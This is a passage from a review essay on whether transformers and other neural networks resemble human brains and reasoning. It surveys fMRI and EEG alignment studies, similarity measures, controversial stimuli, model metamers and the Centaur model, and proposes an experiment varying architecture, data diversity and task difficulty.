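- Transformers that read only from left to right, as GPT-2 does, no longer did consistently better than those that read in both directions.
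- They also did not consistently beat recurrent networks, so this comparison gives no reason to think that attention makes a network's language processing more like the brain's.

These results apply only to the three sets of recordings. Hadidi and colleagues found that just one of 28 studies using other recordings chose its test set at random. They also found that studies with longer, more natural stories often find that models that predict words better also fit brain data better. But such a link wouldn't show that the brain is trained to predict words. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* proposes that language models fit brain data because they discover many useful features of language by learning to predict text, and that the brain could have acquired these features in some other way.

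### Sentence length, position and untrained networks

Feghhi and colleagues asked which features of the text GPT-2 used to predict brain activity. They began with sentence length and position in the passage, then added more complex features one at a time. The passages came from two experiments, and the researchers held back whole passages for testing.

| Features | Share of GPT-2's fit explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
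|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Static word vectors added | 81% | 90% |
| Separate vectors for different senses of a word added | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure added | 90% | 98% |

Most of the fit therefore didn't require anything that GPT-2 computes from context. The static word vectors came from a version of the text in which nouns replaced pronouns, but the result was about the same without this replacement.

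Sentence length and position alone accounted for at least 98% of the fit of an untrained GPT-2. Although its connections are random, the network represents length because the units in its first layer have a slightly positive average output, and the researchers added up the activity for all the words in a sentence. If the average is 0.3 per word, a sentence of 10 words adds up to 3 and one of 20 words to 6. The network represents position because GPT-2 adds a code for it to every word, and even random codes produce similar activity for sentences in the same position.

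This removes the main support for the idea that a transformer's architecture is brain-like before training, at least in these recordings. Untrained networks also predicted brain activity well in vision, where convolution gives them a plausible visual bias, but the untrained GPT-2 seems to have matched the brain mostly by tracking word count.

However, a simple feature can predict a complex brain response. In the electrode recordings, activity in many places rises during a sentence, apparently as the reader builds up its meaning. A word's position predicts this rise, but the brain may not be representing position. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that these recordings are poorly suited to determining which aspects of language produce the match.

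### Later results for and against

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* defends the earlier findings, reporting that correlations between language models and fMRI recordings remain when the models' activity is reduced to fewer dimensions and when researchers use other measures of similarity. The correlations also appeared only for models trained on human language. Having many adjustable features is therefore not enough to explain the correlations, but word meanings could still explain them, since a model must be trained on human language to learn what its words mean.

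Yang, He and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, using recordings of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Transformers predicted activity in widespread and largely overlapping parts of the brain in all three languages, so the match is not specific to one language or group of listeners.

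But the match barely changed from one layer of the model to the next. If a transformer processed language in the same stages as the brain, its early and late layers should predict different regions. Contextual vectors also did not consistently outperform static ones, though they explained some activity that static ones could not. Hadidi and colleagues had found a consistent advantage for context, so the result may depend on the models or the recordings. Yang, He and colleagues also found that the fit across layers followed neither how well each layer predicted words nor how much it compressed information. They suggest that the models and the brain share information about words that survives from layer to layer, regardless of how each system uses it.

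The most negative result comes from Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*. Jia required a model to pass four tests:

- Its features had to predict held-back brain activity better than simple features and scrambled versions of the model did.
- Its pattern of matches across brain regions had to resemble the pattern between one brain recording and another.
- Removing a particular kind of information from the model had to impair the prediction of matching brain responses.
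- The match had to be reasonably close to the match between brain recordings.

None of the 146 model-brain comparisons passed any of the four tests. Controls such as shifting the model's activity in time did as well or better.

Jia checked that the tests could detect a real match by replacing the model with a brain recording. In one set of recordings, repeated runs matched each other on all nine summary measures. In another, one person's recordings didn't match another's on any of the nine, so a language model's failure there is little evidence against it. The models also made unusually poor predictions, with a positive raw score in only 35 of 414 predictive comparisons. These models had no demonstrable match in these data, but that is weak evidence that other models and recordings would show none.

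### The language network and reasoning

Even a perfect match in most of these studies would leave Ma and Peters's question about higher cognition open, because the studies usually examine the language network, a group of regions, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond when people hear or read sentences. According to *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025), this network is not activated when people work with numbers, interpret actions or judge what someone else is thinking, if the task doesn't involve words.

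People use the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions separate from the language network, for demanding tasks that don't involve language. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) cites studies of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, as further evidence that language and general thinking depend on different systems. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) treats the match between language models and the language network as evidence about competence in the rules and patterns of language, which is different from the ability to reason.

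A language model has no such clear division between a part that reads the puzzle and a part that solves it. Its activity could match that of the brain's language network because it represents the words "dax" and "wug" as a reader does, even if it solves the puzzle in a way that no person would. To compare how the model and people solve puzzles, researchers have to record people's brains while they do so.

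### Brain activity during abstract reasoning

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition During Abstract Reasoning*, did this with longer puzzles like the ABA one. Each puzzle was a row of eight icons with the last one missing, which people chose from four options. The rows followed eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC and ABCDEEDC, with different icons each time. Twenty-five people took part, and the full experiment had 400 puzzles. Eight open language models received the same puzzles with words in place of the icons.

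| | Accuracy | Correlation with people's accuracy by pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75% | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | Under 40% | 0.67 |

The most accurate of these models was the least like people in which patterns were hard for it, while Phi-4 was much less accurate but had a more human-like pattern of difficulty. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor guide here to how closely a model resembles people, even in behaviour. However, each correlation is based on only eight patterns, and with so few, a value of 0.7 is barely distinguishable from chance.

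The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama with extra training to reason step by step. Pinier and colleagues suggest that this training made its errors more human-like. That is possible, but the evidence is a comparison of one pair of models. Three leading commercial models at the time got 99% to 100% of the puzzles right, so they made almost no errors to compare.

The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and an eye tracker. They averaged the signal at the front of the head each time a person's gaze landed on an icon. This let them follow people's thinking at its own pace instead of measuring only the moment people pressed a button.

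They then chose the layer of each model that best separated the eight patterns, which on average was about halfway through the model. They used representational similarity analysis to compare that layer with the brain signal across all 28 pairs of patterns.

The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was statistically significant. They were higher than those for activity around the button press (−0.05 on average) or between puzzles (−0.09). This difference was significant across the eight models, but all eight were compared with the same averaged brain data, so they aren't independent confirmations.

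A brain or a model could also tell the patterns apart without reasoning. AAABAAAB has two different icons and ABCDEEDC has five, so a brain that merely responded less to repeated pictures would respond differently to the two rows, and so would a model that tracked repeated words. Pinier and colleagues did not intervene on the models' activity, so it's also unknown whether anything like the symbol abstraction heads of Llama3-70B separated the patterns.

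This is the most relevant of the brain comparisons because people and models were solving the same abstract problems. Its result could mean a weak match or none. Pinier and colleagues note that the small sample and noisy EEG signal could have hidden a stronger match, and that people saw pictures while the models read words.

### Better models and pictures of everyday scenes

The largest comparison used far more data but a less suitable task. In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared 630 models with fMRI recordings of four people looking at thousands of photographs. They gave the 594 vision models the photographs and the 36 language models a written caption for each photograph. They measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which is closely related to representational similarity analysis.

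Models that performed better also tended to match the brain better. The correlation was 0.89 for language models, using a combined score on several tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 0.53 for vision models, using accuracy at classifying images. These correlations measure how consistently the match improves with performance, not how close the match is. The correlation could still be 0.89 if the similarity scores ranged only from 0.01 for the worst model to 0.03 for the best.

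Shen and colleagues describe this as convergent evolution, like the camera-type eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately. But the language models came from a handful of families, and the better ones tended to be larger. This calls for caution because Gröger and colleagues found that size alone can raise similarity scores, although they compared models only with other models. Vision transformers matched the brain slightly better than convolutional networks with the same accuracy. This mildly supports attention, but these models also differed in other ways, such as their training.

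The researchers also followed some models through training. In language models, the match to the brain began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%, when scores on two language tests were only halfway to their maximum. The 2025 version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* suggests that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards better performance. The 2026 conference version more cautiously calls them an early correlate of learning. The later wording is better, because a model could learn early on that "dog" and "cat" are related, which would improve the match, and later learn to reason in some unrelated way.

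Even a very close match would be little evidence that the models reason as people do, because the people in the scanner were not solving problems. A person looking at a dog on a beach and a model reading "a dog on a beach" can both represent a dog and a beach without combining them in the same way. The high scores on reasoning tests measure what the models did, not what the people did in the scanner. Shen and colleagues list this among their limitations, and the 2026 version adds that the language results reflect a match in the meaning of visual scenes.

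### Models specialised for one kind of thinking

A single score for the whole brain can also hide which regions a model predicts well. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six specialised versions of a language model, for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and for reasoning. They either instructed the model to focus on the subject or trained it further on suitable text. They then tested whether each version best predicted the brain regions that earlier studies had linked to its subject.

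For each set of regions, the researchers ranked the six versions by how much better each predicted activity inside the regions than outside them. The main score is 3.5, the average expected from random ranks, minus the average rank of the matching versions. If the matching versions ranked second on average, the score would be 1.5. The researchers repeated the test with three base models and three sets of fMRI recordings, from 62 people in all.

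The score was above zero in all 18 combinations and significantly above zero in 12. The best result, 1.56, came from instructing a Llama model and testing it on three people who listened to many stories. In that test, every matching version ranked first or second. Over all 62 people, the average scores for the different models and methods were between 0.17 and 0.49, an improvement of less than half a place in the ranking. The matching version's correlation with brain activity was only about 0.001 higher than that of the others.

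Small effects can still be informative if controls rule out other explanations. Making the models experts in subjects such as typewriter restoration, or training them on pirate English, did not produce the same pattern. Training on pirate English changed the models' activity more than the specialised training did, so the size of the change doesn't explain the effect. Giving a model just a list of words from each subject worked less well in seven of nine comparisons but as well or better in the other two, so some of the effect may come from vocabulary.

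Specialisation barely changed the overall accuracy of the predictions, so a study that reported only the whole-brain average would have missed the effect.

Sourati and colleagues predicted where each match should and should not appear, as a principled resemblance requires, and their prediction extends beyond the language network. However, the participants were listening to stories or reading sentences. If a version of the model that focuses on reasoning predicts activity in brain regions involved in reasoning, this may be because both respond when a story is about someone working something out. The match doesn't show that the model and the participant would work it out in the same way.

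### What independently trained models share

A single model could predict brain activity for many reasons. It has thousands of features, some of them accidents of its design or training, and a regression can use any that happen to improve the prediction. Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, therefore asked whether the features that different models share are also the ones they share with the brain.

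Hosseini and colleagues looked for sentences and images that different models represented similarly, and for others that the models represented differently. For example, several models might all place one sentence closer to a second than to a third, but differ on another three sentences. If models match the brain because they have all converged on its representations, they should match it better on the material they represent similarly. The researchers found this for both language and vision.

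Two models that both match the brain very closely must also match each other. If both models' similarity tables have a correlation of c with the brain's, the correlation between the models' tables must be at least 2c² − 1. With c = 0.9, that minimum is 0.62. But with c = 0.2, a more typical value, the correlation could be as low as −0.92, which means the models could disagree almost completely, so arithmetic alone did not guarantee the result.

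This is stronger evidence than a high score for one model. The researchers chose the material using only the models, then made a prediction about brains that could have failed. They compared the same models on both kinds of material, so having many adjustable features can't by itself explain why the match was better on one kind. An accident in one model's training can't explain it either, because other models would be unlikely to share it.

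However, models can share a confound. If one set of sentences varied more in length, the models might agree more about them and also predict brain activity better. Language models also learn from similar text with similar architectures, so their agreement may have causes unrelated to the brain. Hosseini and colleagues' claim that convergence on the same representations causes the match with the brain goes somewhat further than this kind of evidence supports.

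In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) dealt with the second problem for vision by comparing networks with different architectures and training tasks. They split the networks' activity into hundreds of thousands of dimensions and measured how widely other networks shared each one. The most widely shared dimensions were also the most similar to activity in the human brain.

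If the same holds for language, the match is not accidental, but attention doesn't explain it, because networks without attention would have the shared features too. This would fit Hadidi and colleagues' finding that recurrent networks predict brain activity about as well as transformers. Researchers still disagree about how far such sharing goes. One question in a debate announced by CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, was whether features that networks don't share must also be absent from the brain. They need not be, because a feature found only in networks with attention could still correspond to something people do when they solve a puzzle. A method that looks for what all networks share would miss that feature.

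## Experiments that would separate coincidental from principled resemblance

Networks that solve a task in different ways can all match people on a single score, so an informative test has to measure something on which those networks differ. For behaviour, Ma and Peters recommend comparing whole distributions of responses, to check that the network gives each possible response to every stimulus about as often as people do.

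### Comparing all the answers

Suppose a puzzle has one correct answer and two wrong ones, and two networks are as accurate as people:

| | Correct | Mistake 1 | Mistake 2 | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | |
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The last column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(r) is the share of people who give response r and q(r) is the network's probability of giving it, the divergence is

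D = Σ p(r) log [p(r) / q(r)]

For network B, the correct answer contributes 0.80 × log 1 = 0. The mistakes contribute 0.15 × log 3 = 0.165 and 0.05 × log ⅓ = −0.055, for a total of 0.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A network that erred at random, making both mistakes equally often, would score 0.03, so network B is less like people than that network.

The measure needs a lot of data. With k possible responses and n human answers, chance alone makes even a perfect network appear to diverge by about (k − 1)/2n, which is 0.05 nats for 20 answers to this puzzle and 0.01 for 100. The divergence is also infinite if one person gives an answer that the network assigns zero probability, even by pressing the wrong key. Ma and Peters point out that the divergence measures how much two systems differ but not how, and recommend adding simpler summaries, such as a table of which answers people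 confuse with which.

### Individuals, reaction times and learning

Pooled answers can hide differences between individuals. The 15% in the table could mean that everyone makes mistake 1 on 15% of puzzles, or that 15% of people have misunderstood the rule and always make this mistake. On two similar puzzles, only 0.15² = 2.25% of people would make the mistake twice in the first case, compared with 15% in the second. Ma and Peters suggest training many copies of a network with different random starting points or experience and treating each copy as an individual. Researchers could then check whether the copies differ from one another as people do.

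Reaction times are harder to compare, because a feedforward network does the same amount of computation for every input. Ma and Peters suggest feeding the network's output into a process that accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Binz, Akata and colleagues instead assumed, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), that people respond more slowly when a model's probabilities are more evenly spread. This measure can reveal which puzzles people find hard, but it can't distinguish networks A and B, because their probabilities are equally spread out.

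Learning gives a network more chances to differ from people, because two learners can make different mistakes before reaching the same accuracy. In a laboratory, people and networks can receive the same examples in the same order, whereas nobody knows exactly which examples a child has encountered. A network that has already learned other tasks should get as little extra training on the laboratory task as possible, since almost any large network could master it with enough training.

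### Stimuli on which models disagree

Accurate models mostly give the same answers on ordinary test items, so these items barely distinguish them. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) constructed images for which two models give different answers. A person's answer must then contradict at least one of the models.

They began with random noise and adjusted it to raise a score. If model A should see a 7 and model B a 3, the score is the smallest of these four numbers:

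- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

Suppose A assigns 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B assigns 0.8 to a 3 and 0.15 to a 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, so the score is 0.8. If both models assigned a high probability only to a 7, the score would be close to 0.

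One study compared nine models of digit recognition with 30 people and seven models of object recognition with 60. No model predicted a person's judgments as well as the average judgments of other people did. The best models had learned what images in each category look like, not just how to label them. But on ordinary handwritten digits, models that had learned only to label images matched people better, so the choice of test items changed which model seemed most human.

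The same approach works for language. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. Nine language models predicted people's choices about equally well on random pairs, but differed clearly on pairs chosen to make them disagree. For example, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" much more probable than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

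GPT-2 was still the best model overall. Two other transformers, BERT and XLM, and both recurrent networks predicted people significantly less well than people predicted one another. Attention is therefore not enough for a close match, though the transformers also differed in how they were trained, and all these models are now old.

A controversial stimulus can show that one model is more like people than another, but the closer model may still be wrong. For the ABA puzzle, "dax um wug ?" distinguishes using variables from copying. A computer could search for more such puzzles, since ten syllables give only a million six-syllable sequences.

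### Model metamers

Controversial stimuli compare models' answers. Model metamers test what a particular layer of a network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated them as follows:

- Record a layer's activity when the network receives a natural image or sound.
- Start with random noise and adjust it until the layer's activity is nearly the same.
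- Ask people to identify the result.

If a network layer discards only what people also ignore, people should still recognise the object or word in the layer's metamers, which are stimuli made to produce nearly the same response in that layer as an original. For ten vision networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last ones, although the networks classified the metamers as easily as the originals. Many of these images looked like noise. Three of the networks were among the top four on a benchmark for predicting brain activity, so good predictions did not guarantee that people could recognise a network's metamers.

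Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than required by the task. This suggests that each network's solution is partly coincidental, even if it also shares features with other networks and the brain.

Architecture seems to matter too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers made for several convolutional networks at once could look natural and recognisable, while those made for several transformers did not.

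The method could also test networks that solve puzzles. Suppose a network always copies the syllable two places back. It would answer "um" to both "dax um wug ?" and "zup um wug ?", so the two puzzles can produce the same activity once it has selected that syllable. People who ignore "um" as filler would answer "dax" to the first and "zup" to the second, so the network would fail the test.

A network must pass this test to share people's invariances, but passing doesn't prove that it shares all of them, because people may ignore things that the network doesn't. Passing also doesn't show that the network uses the same algorithm as people, since two systems can discard the same information and then process the rest differently.

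It is hard to find inputs for graph networks that people can also judge. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered the edges or node features of graphs while keeping a layer's activity almost constant. They found that standard graph networks ignore very large changes. But they measured human-like invariance with a formula that checks whether similar graphs get similar labels, which can't replace asking people. ARC puzzles would be better material because people can look at their coloured grids and solve them.

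### Interventions with matching predictions

Changing the same signal in a network and a brain and comparing the effects tests their resemblance more directly than comparing their activity does. Driscoll and colleagues silenced a group of units in recurrent networks, which impaired performance only on tasks with a delayed response. If monkeys use a similar mechanism, silencing the corresponding neurons should impair delayed responses but not immediate ones. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons should not have this effect.

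Another experiment could test whether the task signal controls the colour and shape signals in monkeys that switch between rules. If it does, shifting neural activity from the shape-task pattern towards the colour-task pattern should strengthen the colour signal and reverse the response to a red bunny. Li and Webb found the equivalent in small networks, where swapping a rule signal changed the network's answer.

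If several such predictions held, that would be strong evidence of a shared mechanism, because altering a signal that merely accompanies the decision would not produce the predicted effects. The main difficulty is finding the corresponding neurons. In people, magnetic stimulation and brain damage affect large areas, so they can test only coarse predictions.

### Why similarity measures disagree

The result of comparing internal activity can depend on the measure. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* cites a review that lists well over 30 methods and warns against treating prediction as similarity.

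Suppose a brain responds to an object's shape but not its colour. It produces 1 for squares and −1 for circles. A network has one unit that does the same and another that produces 3 for red and −3 for green. With one red and one green object of each shape, the standard measures give these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance in the brain's activity that the network predicts | 100% |
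| Variance in the network's activity that the brain predicts | 10% |
| Representational similarity analysis, using squared distances | −0.41 |
| Centred kernel alignment | 0.11 |

All four are correct. The network contains everything needed to predict the brain, but most of its own activity concerns colour. The last two measures would agree if the similarity analysis also centred the data.

Similar asymmetries occur in real recordings. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes research in which vision networks predicted neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features less well. This imbalance did not appear between two brains. A study that measured prediction in only one direction would have missed the difference.

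Researchers can choose between similarity measures by testing them on cases where they know the answer. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, ask whether a measure separates models that behave differently. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends comparing a model with a brain through the same kind of mapping that aligns one animal's brain with another's. This standard is sensible because it doesn't require a closer match than two brains have, or allow a more flexible mapping than the one used between brains. Choosing the measure before seeing the results also prevents researchers from picking whichever gives the best score.

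### Centaur and the difference between training and fitting

Some researchers fit networks to human behaviour directly. This is useful for predicting people, but it can't show whether the demands of a task alone lead to human-like solutions. The two kinds of training minimise different quantities:

Task training: −log q(correct answer)

Fitting to people: −log q(answer the person gave)

The quantity that fitting minimizes, averaged over people's answers, equals the divergence D plus a constant that depends only on the people. For the puzzle in the opening table, the constant is 0.61, so network A scores 0.61 and network B scores 0.72. Fitting therefore reduces the divergence directly, and a low divergence after fitting mainly shows that the fitting worked. Task training rewards only the correct answer. If a task-trained network still makes mistake 1 three times as often as mistake 2, as people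 do, the cause must lie in the task, the architecture or the training examples.

Centaur is the best-known fitted model. Binz and colleagues took the language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained a small set of added parameters on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people left out of the training data, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for specialised cognitive models. It also predicted choices better than Llama in new kinds of experiment, including one on logical reasoning, although its training data contained no logical reasoning studies.

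These results show that fitting Centaur to human choices taught it something general about them, but not that learning to do the experiments well would have produced the same behaviour. Even the original Llama isn't a clean test of that, because it learned from text written by people, including their mistakes.

Critics have also questioned whether Centaur behaves like a person when it runs on its own. If someone chooses one option for 55 trials and another for the next 45, a model that always repeats the person's last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But when that model runs on its own, it repeats its own last choice and never switches.

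Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a milder version of this problem. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well when making its own, and in some runs it never switched. However, the choices it predicted came from a simulated learner, not from people. Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test with changing rules.

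The evidence conflicts on a third task, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned human-like rewards and explored in a human-like way when it ran on its own, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The two groups analysed different statistics, so Centaur could match people on average but not from trial to trial.

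Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the task instructions from Centaur's prompts or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with the false order is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the prompt still contained the participant's earlier choices, and someone predicting the next choice would be right to trust those over an order the participant had evidently not followed. But Centaur's success without any instructions does show that a model can predict people's choices well without understanding the task.

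*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. In *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reported critics' examples, such as Centaur recalling far more digits than people can.

A model with these faults can still help researchers find explanations. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had an automated system develop theories of how people choose between products, using only choices simulated by Centaur. They then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with people. The better theory's predictions of how often people chose each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 points for two classic theories. Theories that the system had developed from the ten experiments themselves were off by about 13 points.

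Jagadish and colleagues explain that a simulator only has to reproduce the differences that separate competing theories, not every detail of behaviour. For the question about task demands, Centaur could help design experiments and estimate how predictable people are. Binz and colleagues also suggest training different architectures on their data from scratch, to see whether attention describes human thinking better than others do. That would show which architecture most easily learns to imitate people, but not which one becomes like them by learning a task.

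### A study that varies architecture, data and difficulty

No single comparison can separate the four explanations of human-like solutions, because existing networks tend to differ in several ways at once. One study could vary the main factors independently with an extended version of the ABA puzzle:

- **Architecture:** a transformer, a graph network, a recurrent network and a plain perceptron. In the graph network, every syllable receives an equally weighted sum of messages from all the others, so nobody draws helpful edges by hand. All four learn one vector for each syllable and receive the same information about position.
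- **Data diversity:** three levels, which differ in the size of the vocabulary and in how many syllables appear in only one role. The rules and the number of training examples stay the same, so that diversity doesn't also change the difficulty.
- **Difficulty:** three sets of puzzles. The easiest contains only triples, the next adds triples with fillers, and the hardest adds longer patterns such as ABBA. Each set includes the easier ones, so any network that solves the hardest set also solves the others, as Cao and Yamins's definition requires.

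This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Training each in two sizes from ten random starting points would require 720 small networks, far fewer than the 11,000 in the grid-cell study.

To match the networks on performance, researchers could save each one when it first solves 90% of the new puzzles in its own set. They should test it again after much longer training, since some networks develop a general signal for the rule only after they become accurate. If an architecture never reaches 90%, they should report the failure rather than omit the architecture from the results.

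The comparison with people should use puzzles that no network has practised. Some should have no correct answer, such as completing "dax wug ?" after seeing "ga ti mi", which fits neither ABA nor ABB. If networks and people give similar answers to these, the resemblance can't be explained by both being correct.

Likeness here means how much closer a network's answers are to people's than a baseline's answers are. The baseline is as accurate as the network but makes its errors at random, and it picks at random on puzzles without a correct answer. The controls repeat the comparison with new random starting points, other network sizes, newly chosen controversial puzzles and, for internal activity, other similarity measures.

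| View | Greater difficulty | Architecture | Greater data diversity | Under the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks force one solution | Likeness rises in every architecture | Differences shrink as difficulty rises | Little effect on the hardest set | Likeness remains |
| Attention and graph structure favour human-like solutions | Little effect | Transformers and graph networks are more like people at every level | Little effect | The advantage remains |
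| Training experience matters more | Little effect | Little effect | Likeness rises in every architecture | Likeness remains |
| The resemblance is superficial | No lasting effect | No lasting effect | No lasting effect | Likeness falls to the baseline |

The results could also combine these patterns. Architecture might matter only when the data lack diversity, which would support Goyal and Bengio's idea that a built-in bias can substitute for data. Or the networks might become more like one another on harder puzzles but no more like people, which would suggest that difficulty narrows the range of solutions but that people are solving a different problem.

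Noisy data could hide a real likeness, so a result in favour of the superficial view would need extra checks. The researchers should confirm that their measures detect a match between two random halves of the human participants. They should also fit networks to one half's answers and test them on the other's. If even these networks didn't score above the baseline, the study couldn't support any of the four views.

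### The human data and what is feasible now

The study would need about 100 people to answer each test puzzle to reduce the chance error to about 0.01 nats when there are three possible answers. Sixty puzzles would require 6,000 answers. Collecting that many is realistic, since Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte collected 24,600 judgments online by having 30 people each judge 820 images.

Researchers can vary people's practice, though not their architecture. Some participants could practise with a few syllables in fixed roles and others with many syllables in changing roles, to see whether more varied practice affects people and networks in the same way. Recording every practice answer and its timing would provide learning curves and reaction times. Testing the same people again a week later would show which mistakes each person makes consistently and which are random.

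Researchers could train the networks, intervene on their internal activity and collect all the behavioural data with existing methods. Brain recordings would be harder. The EEG study of people solving similar pattern puzzles was inconclusive, so a new study would need more people or a less noisy method. Precise interventions on brain activity are possible only in animals, which would need to be tested on simpler rules.

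People's earlier experience is the hardest thing to match. Ma and Peters suggest first training networks on many tasks like those for which evolution and development shaped the brain. Researchers could add this training as a fourth factor, but they would have to choose the tasks without knowing which parts of human experience matter for solving the puzzle.
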